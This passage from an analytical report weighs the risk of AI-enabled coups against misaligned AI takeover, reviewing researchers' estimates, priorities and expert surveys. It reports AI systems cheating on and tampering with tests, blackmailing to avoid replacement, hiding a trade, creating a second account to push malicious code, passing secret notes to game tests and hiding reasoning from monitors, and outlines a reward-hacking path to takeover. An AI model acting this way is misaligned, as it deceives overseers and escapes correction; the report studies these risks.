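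The commenter considers the race that a coup might end, but not the extra racing and concealment that come before it. Davidson's argument, though, depends on people believing the protections will work. A government that fears a rival's coup but doubts any safeguard against it may race harder. Another commenter on *AI-enabled coups* worried that leaders would respond to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies.

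### Measures that affect both risks

Davidson thinks it is better to judge particular measures than to argue about coups in general. The table sorts the main measures by Davidson's view of their effects.

| Measure | Risk of human takeover | Risk of AI takeover | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | Lower | Lower | They look for hidden aims, whatever the origin of those aims |
| Information security | Lower | Lower | It makes tampering with a model harder |
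| Protection against secret loyalties | Lower | Lower | It also makes it harder for a misaligned AI to pass its aims to later models |
| Guardrails and control measures | Lower | Lower | They limit what a model can do for a plotter or for itself |
| Clear rules for AI in government and the military | Lower | Lower | They leave people and AI systems less room to misuse important roles |
| Transparency about AI abilities and uses of computing power | Lower | Probably lower | Outsiders can notice dangerous projects |
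| A single centralised AI project | Higher | Possibly lower | One group holds the most powerful AI, but it may face less competition |

Most of these measures protect against both risks because a human plotter and a misaligned AI need similar things: a model with hidden aims, access to powerful systems, and little oversight. Finnveden agrees that audits help with both, and suggests that governments worried about coups might insist on far more of them than AI companies would otherwise do. Davidson hopes that the danger of coups could also persuade people who are unconvinced by the evidence for misalignment to slow AI development.

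Davidson is less sure about how transparency affects the risk of AI takeover. Someone who trusts one company to win the race and solve alignment might worry that outside scrutiny would hinder that company. Davidson replies that nobody should trust any company that much.

Preventing human power grabs and preventing AI takeover conflict most clearly over a centralised project. Davidson guesses that such a project would raise the risk of human takeover and reduce the risk from misalignment, and advises people worried about either risk to be wary of judging the project by that risk alone. Suppose it made a human takeover five percentage points more likely and an AI takeover two points less likely, so that the chance of no takeover fell by three points. If a human takeover would lose 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it, the project would raise expected value by 1.5 points. If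 a human takeover would lose 50%, the project would lower expected value by half a point.

Training AI systems to refuse to help with coups could also conflict with preventing AI takeover, although Davidson's list of measures does not separate such training from other guardrails. One commenter on the post suggested that developers should never train "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction, because whoever controls such a model could use it to seize power. But the same commenter recognised that the more an AI has to resist sophisticated attempts to misuse it, the more its developers must give it values of its own, which is unsafe if they can't make those values good. Another commenter preferred AI that humans can always adjust, because mistakes in an AI's values might otherwise be permanent.

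Whether training an AI to refuse to help with power grabs lowers the risk of AI takeover depends on how well developers can limit the AI to refusing. An AI that only declines to plan a coup is still under human control. One that acts on its own to stop a suspected coup could resist a legitimate government by mistake, or use the suspicion as an excuse to take power.

If an AI takeover would lose all of the future's value and a human takeover only 10% of it, a measure that makes human takeover one percentage point less likely does more harm than good if it makes AI takeover more than a tenth of a point more likely. If the two takeovers are equally bad, the measure is worthwhile as long as it adds less than a full point to the risk of AI takeover.

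## Researchers' estimates of misalignment and the priorities they recommend

Published estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to more than 90%. They are hard to compare because some people estimate the chance of human extinction and others the chance of a takeover. Some estimates cover only the period up to a particular year, or assume that governments do nothing. People who give similar estimates often recommend different work.

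### Near-certain disaster and the case for a halt

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives one of the highest estimates. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively. MIRI thinks a strong enough response could prevent extinction.

The estimate rests mainly on general arguments about very capable AI. Progress is unlikely to stop at human ability. AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go and became far better than any person in three days. An AI that can finish long, difficult projects has to persist despite obstacles, and people who want to retrain it or switch it off would be obstacles. Developers cannot yet reliably choose an AI's goals. Natural selection favoured people who ate well by giving them a taste for sugar and fat, which became a poor guide to nutrition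 once they could make junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similarly rough substitutes for the goals developers want.

Developers currently improve their models by correcting them after they fail. MIRI expects many of the worst problems to appear only when an AI is too capable for people to correct, so developers would have to succeed on the first attempt.

MIRI has studied the technical problem of alignment for two decades and thinks the field is nowhere near solving it. It mainly recommends that governments stop anyone from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) describes how they could do so. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans new training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model.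 Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.

To enforce these limits, governments would track the specialised chips that AI developers need. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of operations, so the coalition would also restrict some research. People could still use existing AI.

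Scher and colleagues, who work on governance at MIRI, want a halt to AI development that lasts until researchers have solved the critical problems in alignment, which could take decades. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it might gain a couple of years.

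Scher and colleagues would want a halt even if the chance of extinction were only 10%, well below MIRI's estimate of 90%. They point out that people accept strict rules in fields such as nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A halt would also help to prevent misuse of AI, mass unemployment and conflict between states, so people who are not worried about misalignment might support it.

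A halt would have major drawbacks, including the loss of whatever good more capable AI could do. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian government, although Scher and colleagues think the present course creates more. They acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not exist yet. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 15% chance that if the United States decided today that it wanted a pause and approached China, the talks would end in a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most people in AI safety.

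Someone who is very pessimistic may think political work is better than technical research even if the political work is unlikely to succeed. Suppose p is 95% on the present course but would be 20% after a halt, because researchers would have time to solve alignment. On the logistic curve, a year of technical research that would lower p by one percentage point if p were 50% lowers it by only 0.19 points at 95%. Political work does as much good if it raises the chance of a halt by about a quarter of a percentage point. If p were 50% on the present course and still 20% after a halt, political work would have to raise the chance of a halt by 3.3 points to match the research.

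These numbers are invented, but they show how someone who believes alignment is extremely hard can still conclude that the next researcher should work on treaties. Alignment research would matter even after a halt, because a halt reduces the danger only if somebody uses the extra time to solve alignment.

### Is near certainty justified?

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that the book's case is compatible with any probability between 10% and 90%.

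On this view, developers may not need to align a superintelligence themselves. They could start with an AI that is about as capable as a human researcher and follows instructions on projects that would take a person a year. Its work would be similar to what it did in training, so its good behaviour would not have to carry over to a completely new situation. This AI could then train a slightly more capable successor that people could trust with two-year projects, and so on, so that no AI would have to align one vastly more intelligent than itself.

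In the reply's example, 10,000 copies of an excellent researcher work at ten times human speed. In a month, they would do more than 8,000 researcher-years of work, which would take a field of 1,000 people over eight years. This would help less if alignment required a long series of steps that each depended on the last, because each copy could do only ten months' worth of thinking in that time.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than the best human researchers, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. A commenter on the reply adds that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. Developers can automatically check whether it has tampered with a test, but not whether its alignment research makes the next AI more obedient or only better at avoiding oversight.

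Both sides agree that developers can make an AI behave well on work they can check. It is an open question whether the AI would behave equally well on work they can't check, which is a good reason to doubt estimates of misalignment near 0% or 100%.

### Estimates of about one in three

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he thinks the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years is "like 35%". His colleague Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by 2040 at "around 35 or 40%" in an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*.

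Much of Greenblatt's concern comes from reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task properly. Greenblatt describes one way it could lead to a takeover:

1. Developers train models not to cheat in the ways they notice, which leaves the ways they don't notice.
2. As AI does more of the work at AI companies, people understand less of what it is doing, and more of the cheating goes undetected.
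3. Large teams of AI systems learn to cheat together and to hide it for longer.
4. Eventually, taking control becomes a more reliable way to get a high score than doing the work. AI systems that are building the next model might also give it aims of their own choosing.

Patel was not convinced that a takeover is likely, arguing that a child punished for stealing biscuits usually learns not to steal, rather than to wait until the parents are old and then take everything they own. Greenblatt replied that children inherit instincts to care about their families, and that AI systems get far more practice at whatever training rewards. Patel also expected smaller disasters to make people solve the problem or stop. Greenblatt thought this might happen, but could also imagine the United States and China seeing the danger and continuing to race.

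Greenblatt admits that these arguments are complicated and hard to settle, and that some may be wrong. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", suggesting that more effort could greatly reduce it. In the interview, Greenblatt suggested that fairly ordinary measures might be enough, such as thorough testing, openness about training methods and a willingness to slow down, though companies might fail to take them.

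This belief explains Greenblatt's priorities better than the estimate does. The earlier scenarios range from strong international cooperation to almost no effort, and Greenblatt recommends focusing on the less favourable ones in the middle, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. In one of them, a small team inside a company, with limited computing power for safety, tries to get useful research out of AI systems and prepare for them to take over the safety work. Redwood is also known for its work on controlling AI that may be misaligned.

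### Moderate estimates and other dangers

Alexander's estimate of the danger depends heavily on existing safety work. He defines the point of no return as the point after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems past this point will want to eliminate people, and would raise it to 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encourage. He also expects a really good alignment team, with years to work and plenty of computing power, to lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre, rushed one.

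If those first AI systems do not eliminate humanity, Alexander gives a further 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential. That adds 24 percentage points to the total, slightly more than the risk of elimination by the first systems. This added risk includes AI that is only partly misaligned, AI aligned with an abhorrent regime, and a war or engineered pandemic on the way to superintelligence, so not all of it supports preparation. Alexander is also less worried about dictators than Davidson is, because he thinks few people are sadistic enough to be brutal once their power is secure.

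In summarizing his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, MacAskill called the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)". He recommends pursuing every measure that helps a little, technical or political, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. Because he thinks other challenges, such as coups, are on the same scale, he wants to avoid measures against AI takeover that would make them worse. This advice fits most of his range, but it would be hard to justify if the risk were 99%, because little besides preventing a takeover would then matter much.

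Davidson has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, an estimate associated with his July 2025 appearance on the Future of Life Institute podcast, *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). This is much lower than Greenblatt's estimate for AI takeover, but Davidson argues for working on coup risk largely because so few people do.

As a rough calculation, suppose a coup has a 10% chance and an AI takeover a 35% chance, the two would be equally bad, and doubling the effort on either would remove the same share of its risk. If 50 people work on coups and 1,000 on alignment, one more person would do nearly six times as much good working on coups as on alignment. Even if an AI takeover would cancel the benefit of preventing coups in 35% of cases, that person would still do nearly four times as much good. The result could easily change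 if coups are harder to prevent or much less harmful than assumed, but a moderately high estimate for AI takeover is not enough to change it.

### Researchers who expect alignment to succeed

In their influential essay *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. They argued that developers have much more control over an AI than anyone has over a person or an animal, because developers can inspect and adjust every number in its network, run it as many times as they like, and reward exactly the behaviour they want.

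Some researchers have become more optimistic since then. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that the lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Dalrymple had found models better aligned than he expected, and he is hopeful about methods that use AI to supervise other AI.

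Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), he argues that models learn what people consider good from their training text, and that a little further training is enough to make them act on it. He finds that models have become better at doing what developers intend after more training by trial and error, which should have made them ruthless if the traditional worries were right.

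Garriga-Alonso reinterprets some of the evidence for misalignment. In an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI trader under pressure from its managers made an illegal trade and then hid it. He thinks the AI was guessing what its managers wanted. When its instructions strongly discouraged such trades, it almost never made them. He also cites Cundy and Gleave, who reduced a model's lies from 25% to 5% of cases by training it with a lie detector. He had worried that the model would learn to fool the detector, but the detector kept working.

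Readers disagreed about whether models are as honest as Garriga-Alonso claims. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long document and received invented ones. Garriga-Alonso called this a reliability problem. The reader replied that random mistakes would be less worrying, but these quotations were exactly what would have scored highly if they had been real. Another reader pointed to the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In those tests, the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when it was told to report the problem instead.

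Garriga-Alonso wants to turn to animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism, and preventing anyone from becoming a permanent dictator. When Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, Garriga-Alonso praised Anthropic's work in the comments and urged the company to continue, adding that "the rest of us should go do something else". But he wrote that the situation would be terrible if everybody stopped doing alignment research.

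His advice therefore depends on his judgment that existing teams are enough to keep p low and that more work would add little. Someone could share his optimism about the technical problem and still reject his advice, for example because they expect companies to cut those teams when competition increases.

Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso agree that the current level of investment is working for current models, but disagree mainly about what happens next. Garriga-Alonso expects each aligned model to supervise a successor only slightly smarter than itself, and expects people to learn from failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls. Hubinger worries that a misaligned model could secretly sabotage safety research and pass on its aims to the model it helps to build. It would not need to be capable of taking over the world, because it could leave that to a more capable successor.

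They also disagree about whether the gap in ability between each model and the next will grow. Hubinger thinks it will, because the length of the tasks that AI can complete is growing exponentially. Another commenter replied that several common measures of ability rise in roughly a straight line, so the gap stays about the same. A constant gap would make it easier to believe that each model can supervise the next.

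### Do the priorities follow from the estimates?

The table below uses the model from earlier in the report to show roughly what each estimate would imply on its own. The ratios show how much good a year of preparation does compared with a year of alignment work, on the same assumptions as before (v = 0.5, m = 0 and equal effects at a p of 50%). The table treats each estimate as p, although MIRI's is the chance of extinction if there is no strong political response. It also includes Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone.

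| Person or group | p | Ratio, fixed effect | Ratio, logistic effect | Recommended or chosen work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 90% | 0.2 | 0.56 | An international halt |
| Shlegeris and Greenblatt | 35–40% | 1.2–1.3 | 1.3–1.4 | Reducing misalignment risk, especially at AI companies |
| MacAskill | 1–40% | 1.2–2.0 | 1.3–50 | Many problems at once |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | 1.9 | 19 | Making good futures better |

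The last two rows fit the model fairly well. At 35–40%, though, the model slightly favours preparation, while Shlegeris and Greenblatt work on misalignment. The same arithmetic favours alignment if a year of their work changes p by twice as much as the model assumes, and Greenblatt's view that risk depends heavily on effort is a reason to expect something like that. At 90%, the model favours alignment work, but it counts anything that lowers p as alignment work, so it doesn't show whether technical research or a halt is better.

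Transformer points out that even a 5% chance of extinction could make AI the biggest danger humanity faces. If most other people underestimate that danger, there may be ways to reduce it further with few resources.

Some researchers recommend priorities without starting from a probability of misalignment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society, at a pace set mostly by how quickly people and organisations adapt. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience would help against an attack whether a criminal ordered it or an AI acted by itself. Someone who expects a superintelligence to overpower any defence would find this much less reassuring, so the advice still depends on a view of how powerful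 AI will become.

### How alignment is going

In early 2025, new models behaved in worrying ways. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied frequently, and most models would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being replaced. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. By January 2026, when he published *Alignment is not solved*, he was more optimistic than he had ever been.

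Leike relies mainly on automated audits. One AI puts the model in a difficult situation, such as running a shop for illegal goods, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI judges the model's behaviour. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Fairly simple extra training reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour, which includes blackmail, to almost nothing.

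A model might do well on an audit only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looked into this for Opus 4.5 and removed a set of training data that had made the model much more likely to recognise tests. The model then recognised fewer tests and misbehaved less. If recognising tests had been the only reason it behaved well, its results should have got worse. Leike calls the audits very imperfect and cannot say whether the same is true of other companies' models.

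He thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, they will have to improve a score on a test they can't look at or fully trust. His plan is to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. Claude already writes nearly all of his team's research code. A reader objected that thousands of copies of one model might all make the same mistake, whereas human scientists catch errors because different people make different ones.

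Hubinger, also at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but thinks they have not yet posed the hardest problems. So far, misaligned models have been easy to catch, and some have written out their bad intentions. He is most concerned about training AI to pursue real-world goals over long periods, as the head of a company would. This could reward it for gaining money and influence and for avoiding shutdown. Developers had done little of this training when he wrote.

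At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave a 20–25% chance that such training would prove catastrophic. He gave 10–15% to the danger that training selects a misaligned character from the many a model can imitate, and 5–10% to the danger that the initial training on text causes misalignment. By November 2025, he had lowered the last figure to 1–5%. He does not combine these numbers. If the three dangers were independent, which they probably are not, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 29–39%, close to the estimates from Redwood.

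His priorities follow from which parts of alignment he thinks are hard. He wants researchers to build small, deliberately misaligned models to study, learn to read a model's internal workings, and find ways to supervise AI smarter than themselves. He also wants AI to do much of this research, but expects that people will have to work on the hard parts themselves, partly because there may not be enough time to leave everything to AI at the end.

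Garriga-Alonso warns that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger. Employees of an AI company also have an incentive to make its models seem safe. Leike and Hubinger's views fit both incentives, since they praise current models and call the future problem unsolved. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, takes a similar view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He finds that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to offset the higher stakes.

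Several incidents in 2026 were more serious than anything these assessments describe. In the interview with Patel, Greenblatt recounts a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute used to test Anthropic's model Mythos. The model tried to add malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the institute. When the person running the project objected, the model created a second account and vouched for the code from there.

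Patel describes another case, which OpenAI revealed in August. Between late May and early July, AI systems inside the company hacked a tool for managing software and used it to leave one another secret notes about how to do well on tests. OpenAI noticed only after about a month, when the tool broke down.

Greenblatt had expected bad behaviour to become rarer but more severe as developers trained against it. That was roughly what happened until these incidents, which were more frequent than Greenblatt had predicted. Greenblatt also says the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows more of several kinds of misbehaviour than in GPT-5.5.

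The incidents weaken Garriga-Alonso's case in one respect. He had found it reassuring that models were not clever enough to hide their schemes, but OpenAI's systems hid theirs for weeks. Still, those systems were trying to do well on tests, and there is no sign that they were trying to take over anything. People also discovered what had happened and could learn from it, as he expects. Greenblatt thinks AI systems that secretly cooperate to cheat are already doing an early version of what could lead to a takeover.

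*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the strongest unreleased models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

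The sources are anonymous, outsiders can't examine the tests, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the models are clearly powerful, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Public statements have also become more urgent. In September 2026, quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Hubinger posted that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". His emphasis had changed since his November 2025 essay, which was mostly about what researchers should study.

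Mills reports that some of the employees think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security. Some of the people closest to the technology are moving towards restraint because they fear misalignment, as MIRI did, although many of them are far from certain of disaster.

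Another proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and release only products built on them. This could stop criminals from using the models, but Anthropic points out that an internal model is not necessarily safe. It could still sabotage research or influence its successor, as Hubinger fears. Keeping the models internal would also give a few people sole access to the most powerful AI, which Davidson and his colleagues describe as one route to a coup.

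It would also make outside checks harder. Greenblatt thinks companies already publish too little for outsiders to tell whether they are fixing reward hacking or only training away the examples they catch.

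## What surveys show about risk estimates and priorities

If the model is roughly right, people who think a misaligned takeover is more likely should prioritize alignment more relative to preparation. The positions of a few well-known researchers can't show whether this happens, because their jobs and skills may also influence their views. Surveys cover more people, but few measure both how likely each respondent thinks a takeover is and which problem they think an additional researcher should work on.

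### The Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. The organisers surveyed the attendees in February 2026, before that year's Summit, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly.

The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

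Respondents also judged whether people working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into various areas "on the current margin". The organisers scored the answers from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

| Area | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 |
| Better futures | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on human takeover. Respondents also picked up to three fields, from a list of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

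This is consistent with respondents still worrying about misalignment, because laws, pressure on companies and agreements with China could all make a misaligned takeover less likely. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI, and would have given it "much more".

The small negative score for misaligned takeover also combines opposing views from respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) at different times. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and asked when there would be a 50% chance of it. The median answer was 2033. Those who said 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who gave later dates leaned substantially towards less.

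Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in timing account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, so when someone expects AGI is a poor guide to how much risk they see. With 59 respondents, a correlation of that size just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Perhaps people who expect AGI soon doubt that researchers will solve alignment in time, but the survey's organisers did not ask for reasons.

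Under the model's earlier assumptions, preparation does 1.7 to 3.6 times as much good as alignment work for someone who puts p at 14%, but 0.6 to 0.7 times as much for someone who puts it at 70%. If estimates of misalignment drive priorities, support for work on misaligned takeover should be noticeably higher among people with the highest estimates than among those with the lowest. The published results do not break priorities down by risk estimate, which would have tested this more directly.

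Even that breakdown would be hard to interpret, because the risk question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment. One respondent was thinking mostly of the effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Two people who answered 50% could disagree greatly about misaligned AI, so the survey cannot show that estimates of misalignment risk led respondents to their recommendations.

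### Who answered, and what they thought the question meant

When the organisers published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as possible, one commenter objected that the Summit mostly invites people from a single intellectual circle. The organisers' reading list included memos in which prominent members of that circle urged more work on human takeover. Polling the attendees afterwards and presenting the result as agreement among leaders would then mostly amplify already influential opinions. The commenter guessed that the invitees represent about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

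An organiser agreed that the attendees were a selected group, since the event is about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the commenter suggested. The organisers recommended particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked the memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of aligned AI did very well in the votes, while some of the recommended ones did worse. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, although the organiser did not have complete data on this.

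The votes show that the memos were popular, but not whether attendees already agreed with them. Another commenter listed five groups outside the main circle, including MIRI, academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. An attendee thought about half of these were decently represented. Better representation of MIRI and the campaigners would probably have raised the score for misaligned takeover.

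The question about resources is ambiguous too. Respondents who imagined the whole field growing could favor more resources for every area, but those who imagined dividing a fixed budget had to take resources from some area, most obviously alignment, which has the most. If 1,000 people work on alignment and 50 on preventing coups, as in the earlier figures, moving 50 people from alignment to coup prevention doubles the effort on coups and cuts the effort on alignment by only 5%. Someone who considers misalignment the greatest danger could still support that change.

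One respondent said that every area deserved much more support, so their answers reflected which areas seemed most neglected. The order of the scores is therefore more informative than whether any one score is positive or negative.

MacAskill avoided some of this ambiguity in a smaller survey at the same Summit, which he described in a comment on Hutchinson's post. He asked people to imagine allocating one highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and to rank nine areas by priority. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. Governance after AGI tied for third with AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making. Biological risks came fifth, followed by AI character, AI wellbeing and rights, acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other) and space governance.

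Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond were probably unrepresentative. He did not report their risk estimates. Still, the ranking suggests that the attendees who wanted more work on human takeover had not dismissed misalignment, which they placed above seven other areas.

MacAskill thinks part of the change corrects an imbalance. He estimates that, after adjusting for quality, the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to preventing extreme concentrations of human power. People could want to reduce that ratio without changing their minds about how hard alignment is.

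### Surveys that come closer to the question

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared 111 AI experts' beliefs about risk with some of their recommendations. The answers fell into two clusters. One group of experts saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people had overstated the catastrophic risks, and tended to want AGI sooner. The other group expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and gave more priority to safety research.

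The difference was large on some questions. Field asked experts how much they agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it. Experts' beliefs about whether people can control AI are therefore correlated with their recommendations about how fast to build it.

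One result from Field's survey suggests that concern about alignment and concern about other preparation can go together, though Field did not ask experts to choose between them. Safety researchers were the least likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, and the most likely to agree that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about. Their agreement averaged 4.3, against 3.3 for academics. However, the survey included fewer than a dozen safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, and only about 10% of all the experts Field invited replied.

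*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how people's views changed after they heard an argument for high risk. Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised objections. Among 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to 70%, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

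Estimates and priorities moved in the same direction, but Kestin and Soares do not report whether the same people changed both. Attendees might also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The question compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so someone could strongly agree and hold any view about the priority of coups or digital minds.

People cite many other considerations when they explain their priorities. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), users of the Effective Altruism Forum explained their votes on whether it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve futures in which "we" survive. One took recent language models as evidence that alignment is easy, which leaves governance as the hard problem. Shlegeris thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Others appealed to neglectedness, or doubted that the future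 would be good enough to be worth saving.

The votes are hard to use because the definition of "we" covered any intelligent life originating from Earth, potentially including AI. One participant concluded that most AI takeovers would not count as extinction, and treated preventing them as a way of improving the future. Another ignored the definition because it was so far from ordinary usage. Two people who wanted more work on misalignment could therefore have voted on opposite sides.

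Values also help to predict priorities. In one *EA Survey* of the wider effective altruism community, agreement with ideas labelled "long-term future", "risk neutral" and "digital minds" predicted fairly well whether people favoured causes aimed at the far future. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found that AI risk and animal welfare were the only causes that had gained priority since 2022. Concern about AI risk could include both misalignment and human takeover, so this rise neither confirms nor contradicts the shift seen at the Summit.

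### What larger surveys of researchers add

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that the median was 5% on most versions of the question. The median was also 5% among those who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the result was not due to AI safety enthusiasts.

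The researchers' median estimate of extinction risk was far below the Summit's, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should get more priority. More than half also thought that authoritarian control and inequality each warranted substantial or extreme concern. A low estimate of extinction risk evidently did not make most of them want less safety research, though nobody asked them to weigh it against work on authoritarianism.

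*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the most recently published large survey, analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. It asked researchers to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, power concentration for 3.9% and existential risk for 3.4%.

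The figures for alignment and power concentration are almost equal, but the power concentration category is broader than human takeover. O'Donovan and colleagues give the example of a few companies controlling data, computing power and software. These low figures are consistent with the 5% median for extinction, since someone can take a small chance of extinction seriously and still worry more about misinformation they see every day.

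About 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so. But the first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting very powerful AI does not reliably make people cautious.

The two teams disagree about methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and prevents them from describing risks in their own terms. AI Impacts replies that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that its survey had a response rate of 15%, compared with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who began their survey, but the responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people invited. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but had not published the results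 when it wrote the *FAQ*.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) is a smaller, more recent study that directly compares misalignment with power concentration. In late 2025, 272 experts answered questions over three rounds and saw one another's anonymous answers so that they could reconsider their own. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if current practices continued and then if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

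| Risk | Current practices | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

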